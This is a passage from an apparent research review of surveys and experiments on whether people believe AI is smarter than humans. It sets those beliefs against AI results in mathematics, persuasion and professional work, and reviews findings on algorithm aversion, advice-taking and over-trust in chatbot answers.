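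The same survey shows how much the forced choice matters. When the centre asked how confident people were that others would keep their motivation and sense of purpose as AI advances, 46% were not confident, 15% were, and the remaining 39% took neither side. The statement that 64% chose was only about purpose and meaning, and did not mention how serious the loss would be. However, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) writes in its web summary that nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is likely to "seriously diminish" people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking.

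### Party, age and use

Republicans rate AI's thinking more highly than Democrats do in most of YouGov's comparisons with named people. The exceptions are Trump, Vance and Elon Musk, whom Democrats are more likely to place below AI. Republicans as a group rate AI above everyone on the list except Musk, while Democrats rate it above everyone except Obama, Tyson and Bill Gates. Feelings about the person clearly explain part of these differences. YouGov also found that Republicans use AI more and expect more good from it, so greater use may explain part of the party difference too.

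Republicans and Democrats gave closer answers in an August 2025 survey that compared AI with unnamed professionals. 63% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats expected AI to overtake translators within a decade, but they gave nearly the same answers about weather forecasting, the stock market and medical diagnosis. The sample included about 300 Republicans and 400 Democrats, so even the 9-point gap on translation could be due to chance.

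Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say it beats humans at facts, complex reasoning and creativity. The poll cannot show whether their heavy use of AI or their high opinion of it came first.

Age complicates this picture. In the 2025 poll, 41% of people aged 65 or over never used AI tools, compared with 21% of those under 30. Yet the older group expected more of AI:

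| AI will be better than professionals in a decade at | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 43% | 65% |
| Creating software | 33% | 52% |
| Conducting scientific research | 23% | 41% |

Gaps of around 20 points are too large to be due to chance, even with fewer than 300 people in each group. Young adults may have seen more of AI's mistakes, or they may be reluctant to predict that a machine will outdo them in careers they have just begun. Either way, a group can use AI more than others do and expect less of it, so the link between use and high opinion does not always hold.

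### Other countries, and speed

Comparable figures from outside the United States are scarce. The closest recent ones come from Saudi Arabia. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 335 people there about their confidence in AI's ability to do several kinds of mental work. About 71% were very or somewhat confident in its memory, for tasks such as recalling historical facts, and 68% in its simple decisions, such as recommending a film. For complex decisions, such as medical diagnoses and legal judgments, the figure was 47%.

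Those questions do not mention humans, so a confident answer does not mean the respondent thinks AI is superior. In a second set of questions, respondents compared their trust in AI with their trust in humans. 47% trusted AI more than their own memory to recall personal data such as passwords, and 35% trusted it more than a human expert to plan delivery routes. But 57% trusted a doctor more than AI to suggest a treatment, and 42% trusted a human driver more than a self-driving car to choose a route. The ranking resembles the American one, with machines ahead of humans on stored facts and behind them on medical judgment.

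The percentages themselves are weak evidence of Saudi opinion. Alasmari and colleagues recruited university students and staff and people in their own social networks, and they acknowledge that these participants are probably better educated and more used to technology than the public. The confidence questions also offered two favourable answers ("very confident" and "somewhat confident"), a "neutral" answer and only one unfavourable answer ("not confident"), which may have raised the totals.

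The paper contradicts itself on who trusts AI. Its abstract describes older participants as more sceptical of AI in healthcare, but the results show no significant link between age and trust in AI's treatment suggestions. The abstract also mentions differences between men and women, but the conclusion reports none that are statistically significant. The finding on familiarity is more consistent. People who were more familiar with AI were more confident in its simple decisions, though the link was modest (Cramér's V of 0.229, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). YouGov's result for frequent users is in the same direction.

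None of these American and Saudi surveys included a question about whether AI makes decisions faster than people. The closest question is in Elon's 2025 survey, where 51% of users said that language models had improved the time they spent on annoying tasks. This measures convenience rather than speed, since a person can save time by handing a dull email to a slow system. Pollsters may have thought the answer was obvious, since speed was the first advantage of machines that Fitts and colleagues listed in 1951. The share of people who believe AI decides faster is therefore unknown, as is the share who believe it is faster but no better.

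### How the question changes the total

In Elon's 2025 survey, 49% of LLM users said LLMs are smarter than they are. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied that figure to all adults in its headline, "Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are". Only 52% of adults were users, so the users who agreed make up about 25% of adults. Elon did not ask non-users the question, so the share of all adults who agree could be anywhere from 25% to 73%. It is probably closer to 25%, because people who rarely or never use AI rate it lower in YouGov's poll, but Elon's survey cannot narrow the range.

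Surveys also define "user" differently. Elon's 2025 figure of 52% counted anyone who had ever used a language model. Its 2026 report compares that figure with the 65% of adults who had used one in the past week. Because the 2026 measure is stricter, the comparison probably understates how much use has grown. Other pollsters find fewer users. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and 51% did not use chatbots at all, according to *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026). In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 citizens in April, 39% reported using AI tools at least weekly.

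Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, and Elon found 43%. Their figures for Google's Gemini differ more, at 24% and 38%, so part of the gap may depend on how each survey defines a Gemini user. A narrow definition also affects results on beliefs about AI, because it leaves mostly keen users in the sample, and they are the most likely to call AI smarter.

A "not sure" option can change a total by even more. In its April poll, YouGov asked whether people would do better or worse than a chatbot at picking stocks. Some 35% said worse, 16% better and 13% about the same, while 36% were not sure. Excluding the people who were not sure raises the share who expected to do worse than the chatbot from 35% to 55%. For predicting the winners of national elections, it raises that share from 25% to 36%.

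People seldom leave a survey question blank, even when it has no "not sure" option. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI made them more excited, more concerned or equally both. It offered no "not sure" option, and only 1% gave no answer. Some of the others presumably had no firm view and picked the closest answer. Totals from polls with and without a "not sure" option are therefore not directly comparable.

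An option to choose both the human and the machine has a similar effect. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would want to read their medical scans if AI were proven to be more accurate than a human. 81% wanted AI and a human together, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Without the combined option, most respondents would have had to choose between the two, and both of the smaller numbers could have been far larger. The 3% also doesn't measure how many people think AI reads scans better, because respondents were told to assume that it does.

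## How well do these beliefs match what AI can do?

By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades and had beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds in text chats. Yet none of six leading models met the standard that one research organization sets for its employees. Public opinion only partly matches this record. In July 2026, Americans rated AI well above humans on factual questions, about level with them on complex reasoning and below them on creativity. They probably underrated its reasoning, at least in mathematics, and some evidence suggests they overrated its reliability on facts.

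### Problems that nobody had solved

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The rate therefore rose more than 60-fold. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

People deserve some of the credit. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians also reached other solutions with heavy help from AI, so the number of solutions doesn't measure what AI can do alone.

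*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release by OpenAI that comes closer to such a measure. The company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 (9%). It classed 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly would cost $100 to $1,000.

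A success rate of 9% is low, but human mathematicians had solved none of these problems. Because a list of open problems leaves out everything people have already solved, it can show where AI has overtaken them but not where it lags behind.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast machine might do by trial and error. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

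### Champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people whose skill at persuasion varied widely. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, relative to a non-political chat, and how many more points AI moved it.

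| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They still trailed it by 4.1 points, and their improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these comparisons had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

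AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words after a delay of less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

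AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years collecting for that charity.

These contests were in writing and between strangers, which may suit a chatbot better than a canvasser. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect.

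### Work that an employer would accept

AI does worse at ordinary professional tasks. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November test of six models, including two new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

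A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because errors in mostly correct work can make it unusable. A report with accurate figures and a tidy layout might earn most of the marks, but an employer couldn't publish it if it missed the main finding. Hong found that models struggled to pick out key findings, reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Results also depended on the standard, since two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

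Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, but a broader test had a similar result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compared each AI's work with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the test first came out. The professional still did better on about five in six projects, though newer models may narrow that gap.

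One likely reason AI can prove famous theorems but fail at planning a project is that proofs are easier to check. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can verify. Developers can use such checks to train a model, and the model can use them to find its own mistakes. No comparable check exists for a research plan, which also depends on knowing what colleagues need and have already tried.

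### A year's programming in eleven days

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up a large job comes from software. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of code and that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once. The job took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year, or about 33 times as long.

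The comparison depends on Sumner's estimate of how long three engineers would take, since nobody timed them doing the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But his estimate may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that engineers expect to finish in nine months can take more than two years, because the original program keeps changing while they work.

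Claude wrote up to about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked at first, and most of the 11 days went on repairs, guided by an existing set of tests that made more than a million checks. The new version passed all of the tests before Sumner adopted it, but users or developers still found 19 faults that the old version had not had, all since fixed. Sumner, who wrote the first version of Bun, planned the work and supervised it throughout, so the comparison is between an expert using AI and experts working without it. A project with few tests, or with nobody who knew the code, might gain much less.

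### Where people underrate AI and where they overrate it

The public was almost evenly split on complex reasoning, which seems to underrate AI given the mathematical results. This is partly because people who answered in July could not have known about OpenAI's October release or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But complex reasoning also includes planning a research project, and no model did that to the standard Epoch expects of employees. Someone thinking of that kind of work could reasonably have said that AI is worse.

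Some evidence supports the public's preference for humans on creativity. Professionals usually beat AI in several freelance fields, including design and animation, and Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas. But a proof that eluded mathematicians for decades presumably needed an idea none of them had had. A mathematician and an illustrator could therefore disagree about AI's creativity and both be right about their own field.

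AI's largest lead in the poll was on facts, but the evidence that it is more accurate than humans is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' messages through an automated fact-checker and found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. These messages were written to win an argument, so the models may do better when someone just asks them a question. Even so, whether AI is better than humans at facts may depend on the chatbot.

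People can also underrate the best that AI can do and still trust a particular answer too much. Steyvers and colleagues measured this excess trust in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants read a language model's answer to a question and its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They tended to overestimate that likelihood when they saw the model's default explanations.

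The researchers compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the probability the model assigned internally to those answers, and they call the difference the calibration gap. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers give it 80%, the gap is 20 points. Readers' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did.

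Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual wording had left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

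The persuasion experiments are a newer test of whether people notice errors. Participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Because participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, a belief that machines are superior can't explain these mistakes. People seem to be poor at spotting false claims in a fast conversation, whether a person or an AI makes them.

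### Judging AI as if it were a person

People also use an AI's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

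For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when they would. It predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would often change people's expectations for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations for arithmetic. Overall, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This fits the idea of Dzindolet and colleagues that a machine's mistakes stand out.

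These would be sensible ways to judge a person. Someone who can work out how an economy's savings respond to income can presumably add and subtract. But one of the models, Llama-2 70B, correctly answered a question about savings and income, then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle, then failed on another puzzle with almost the same wording. Vafa and colleagues did not ask participants to judge human answers, so they did not show that people apply exactly the same rules to humans and AI.

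Misjudgments of this kind can make a better model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a student has ten questions of each type. If the student recognizes that the first model is limited and uses it only for arithmetic, all ten answers will be right. If the student gives the second model all 30 questions because it does well at multivariable calculus, ten answers will be wrong.

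The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. Let b be a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here α is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Using the model is worthwhile only if the expected benefit, b, is at least the expected harm, α(1 − b), so b must be at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99, as it might be for medical advice. Vafa and colleagues scaled the average so that perfect foresight would score 1. Answering 50% every time would score 0.5.

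At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models, at 0.569, so people's expectations were only slightly more useful than saying 50% every time. At the 99% threshold, it scored worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion is right in direction, but the difference between the models is tiny. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the figures imply that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's roughly 61%. More importantly, people would have been too confident in the wrong answers of all eight models. The models date from around 2023 and the beliefs are predictions based on the survey, so the exact numbers may not hold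 for today's chatbots.

Many people never ask a chatbot for anything hard enough to show what it can do, which can also lead them to underrate AI. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but writes that it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A person who uses chatbots for emails and recipes might therefore notice little progress, even though Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Opinions can also be out of date. Only a few years ago, djbinder recalls, people were mocking leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

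News that AI has beaten humans on another benchmark, a standard test for AI, may lead readers to expect too much of it at work. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular test.

### Why "smarter than humans" has no single true answer

Even among AI models, the ranking depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models on Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The differences between AI and people are much larger. Mowshowitz reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is often defined as AI that can match people at most tasks.

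Anyone who wants an overall verdict has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose AI leads people by a points in mathematics, and people lead AI by h points in planning research. If mathematics has a weight of w and planning has the remaining 1 − w, AI is smarter overall when w × a is greater than (1 − w) × h, which means when

w > h / (a + h)

If AI leads by 30 points in mathematics and people lead by 10 in planning, AI is ahead overall for anyone who gives mathematics more than a quarter of the weight. Better tests could measure those leads more precisely, but they could not determine what the weight should be. The choice of weight would stop mattering only if AI were ahead in everything, which Epoch's results show had not happened by November 2026.

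The chatbot users who called AI smarter than themselves were making a narrower claim, because each was comparing AI with one particular person. They still had to choose which abilities to compare and under what conditions. For example, whether AI was better at persuasion than the coached debaters depends on whether writing quickly is part of the skill.

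## Does proof that AI performs better win people over?

Psychologists reported in 2015 that watching an algorithm outperform a human can make people less willing to use the algorithm. In 2019, another team found that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had seen different things and compared the algorithm with different people. Both teams used simple statistical methods rather than modern AI, but researchers have since run similar experiments with chatbots.

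### Betting against a better forecaster

In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to act as admissions officers. Participants read details of real business school applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile each had later achieved among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

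The researchers randomly divided the 361 participants into four groups. Some saw how 15 of their own practice forecasts turned out, some saw how 15 of the model's turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten new applicants. They would receive $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was also true when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work, although in one of the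 four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

The table shows how confident participants in the first experiment were in the model and in themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
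| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants' confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its errors. Their confidence in themselves fell by about a quarter of a point after they saw their own errors, a drop that could be chance, even though they were off by 27 percentiles on average and the model by 23. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human, so people generally chose the model only when they were clearly more confident in it. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, and some may have adjusted them to justify the choice.

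Many people also bet on themselves even though they believed the model was better. In the larger of two airline experiments, with 1,036 participants, those who had seen both sets of results expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 9. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

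### Was it a mistake?

Dietvorst and colleagues call this behaviour an error, and on average it cost people money. But some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it ranked only 6 correctly. Seeing the model's results made people's expectations more accurate.

But people who had seen both sets of results estimated the model's typical error less accurately than people who had seen none. The model missed by about 4.4 ranks on average. Those who had seen no results guessed 5.1, while those who had seen both sets guessed 6.5, about 50% too high. The second group put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. Dzindolet and colleagues' idea that a machine's mistakes stand out would explain why they overestimated the model's error but not their own.

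In the admissions task, the model's superiority was also hard to see. Its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. By the standard that determined the bonus, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time. Someone who watched 15 of its forecasts, one applicant at a time, would typically have seen about 12 misses and would have needed a careful tally to notice that it was ahead. This experiment shows how people react to raw results, but not how they would react to a plain statement that the model is more accurate.

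### How far advice moves people

An all-or-nothing choice can't show whether people let an algorithm influence them a little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured this influence with the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

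Suppose someone first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 160, and settles on 130. The person has moved 30 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

Logg and colleagues gave all participants in an experiment the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the estimates of earlier participants.

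| Task | Weight when the source was "an algorithm" | Weight when the source was "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true answer was 164. Someone who first guessed 140 and relied on the advice as much as the average participant would have revised that to about 150 if the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 147 if it was labelled as coming from people. The label had a small to medium effect (d = 0.42).

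Logg and colleagues described the matchmaking experiment to 119 specialist researchers, most of them senior academics, who on average wrongly predicted that participants would give more weight to the advice from people.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm used estimates from 314 people. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for an average of 314 guesses, so participants fell short by about 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

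### Experts, and people's faith in themselves

Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but did not show participants any results. When participants could bet on either the algorithm or another participant, 88% chose the algorithm. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant. Apparent distrust of algorithms can therefore be partly overconfidence.

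Professional experience seems to make people less open to advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

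With human advice, the professionals and the online participants made about equally accurate forecasts. With the algorithm's advice, the professionals did worse because they relied on it less. The comparison covers only three events, and for one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12% chance to something that did happen. The groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Still, if loan officers behave the same way, a bank may find it harder to persuade them to follow its model than to persuade its customers.

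### When people don't believe the evidence

People may also doubt that an algorithm can be better at some kinds of work. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarize six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which are open to interpretation and seem to call for intuition. Consumers considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

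Castelo and colleagues tested the distinction with real advertisements. About 1.8% of people clicked on an ad for financial advice from a human, and nearly as many, 1.6%, clicked on one for financial advice from an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. A click shows curiosity rather than trust, but these people were acting outside a laboratory and didn't know that researchers were watching.

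Castelo and colleagues recommend telling people that the algorithm performs better than humans, but warn that this may not be enough for subjective tasks, where people are less likely to believe that an algorithm is superior even after seeing evidence. The problem was different in the airline experiments, where many people accepted that the model was better and still bet on themselves.

People may be more willing to take an algorithm's advice when the task is presented as objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a second pair of dating ads, both for advice from an algorithm. More people clicked when the ad stated that, according to studies, "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". But that sentence both makes the task sound objective and claims that the method works, so the comparison can't show which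 persuaded people.

Castelo and colleagues also changed how people saw the algorithm. In one experiment, participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.22 among those who had read that share prices depend on feelings and intuition, and 0.41 among those who had read that prices depend on objective indicators. When participants also learned that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, reliance in the "feelings" version rose to 0.36 and the difference between the versions largely disappeared, even though none of this information was about how well algorithms predict share prices.

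### Why the findings conflict less than they seem to

In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly divided, as Logg and colleagues point out. The experiments therefore didn't find that people generally dislike algorithms, although they are often cited as showing this. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments on algorithm appreciation saw how accurate the algorithm had been, so those participants should be compared with the 2015 participants who had seen no results. On that comparison, the two teams' findings mostly agree. There is a small discrepancy in the airline task, where the original participants were about evenly divided between the model and themselves, but 66% chose the algorithm when Logg and colleagues repeated it.

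People's willingness to back an algorithm also depends on the human alternative. In both teams' work, people were more willing to do so when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues observed this only by comparing separate experiments, but Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when they assigned the alternative at random.

The two ways of measuring preference can also give the same person opposite labels. Someone might give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30. By the second team's measure, they appreciate algorithms. But they still give their own first guess a weight of 0.55 against the algorithm's advice, and might well choose their own forecasts if they had to rely entirely on themselves or the algorithm every time.

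Letting people combine their own judgment with an algorithm's may avoid some of their resistance to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A loan officer who can adjust a model's score by a few points might accept it more readily than one who must follow or ignore it.

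Differences in the task also explain why two studies seem to conflict. Logg and colleagues found that people favoured an algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, but participants were estimating a number on behalf of a stranger, and the alternative was the average view of 48 ordinary people. Castelo and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm for dating advice when the advice was about their own love lives and they could get it from a human adviser instead.

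The kind of information people receive may also matter. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms*, found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. A very brief description of the data behind the algorithm shifted preferences strongly in its favour. These findings, which Sunstein and Reisch call highly preliminary, suggest that a short description can win over people who would be put off by a record full of visible errors. This is a problem for anyone who wants trust to depend on performance, because a description of an algorithm's data reveals little about its accuracy.

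### Repeating the experiments with chatbots

The models in these experiments produced a single number, with no explanation. People might treat a chatbot's advice differently, because a chatbot can write, argue and answer questions. In an early test, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered a total of 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a language model. The students gave the advice about the same weight whether they thought it came from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", but they gave it more weight when earlier advice had been accurate.

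Fu and Hanaki (*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, 2024, updated February 2026) found that students in Japan gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 than to advice from other students, even though GPT-4's was hardly more accurate. In their experiment, 87 students estimated how much of each of 30 news articles a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own. On a scale where 100 is a perfect estimate, GPT-4's advice averaged 72.1 and the students' averaged 71.9.

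The students did not see the correct answers as they went along, so they could not judge a source by its past accuracy. Like the participants of Logg and colleagues, they must have relied on what they already believed about the source. In a further experiment, Fu and Hanaki added advice from experts in linguistics. Students relied on the experts more than on other students, but more than on GPT-4 only in some rounds.

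Advice from a chatbot can outweigh better evidence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect that mattered. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who were paid to persuade, had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot may have argued better or at greater length, as the AI did against the champion debaters, so the result doesn't prove that participants thought it was smarter.

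Errors still put people off generative AI, but perhaps less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. They arranged for one, three or five attempts to fail. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had offered at least that much, so it made sense to state the most they were willing to pay.

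| Failures in ten attempts | Average offer | Expected reward if the failure rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the chance of success multiplied by 50 cents. Between one failure and five, the expected reward falls by 20 cents, but offers fell by only 6 cents, so people undervalued the reliable tool most. Some caution was reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions, which takes effort and can go wrong. Participants had no human alternative, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's.

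Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to lower offers more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Offers averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If this holds more widely, AI's failures at tasks people find simple may not drive many users away.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing one. Proof that AI performs better could change the minds of the first group, but it gives the second group no reason to change. Antoniou asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions, some objective and some subjective, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer.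 Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

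## Why do people turn down an AI they think is more capable?

A patient may accept that an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately than a dermatologist and still ask for the dermatologist. More proof of the system's accuracy would not change the patient's mind, because the patient already accepts that it is more accurate. Experiments have suggested several reasons for such choices. Meta-analyses published since 2025 have pooled hundreds of results, which helps show how widely each reason applies.

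### The fear of being an exception

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They also gave less weight to differences in accuracy between providers when one was automated.

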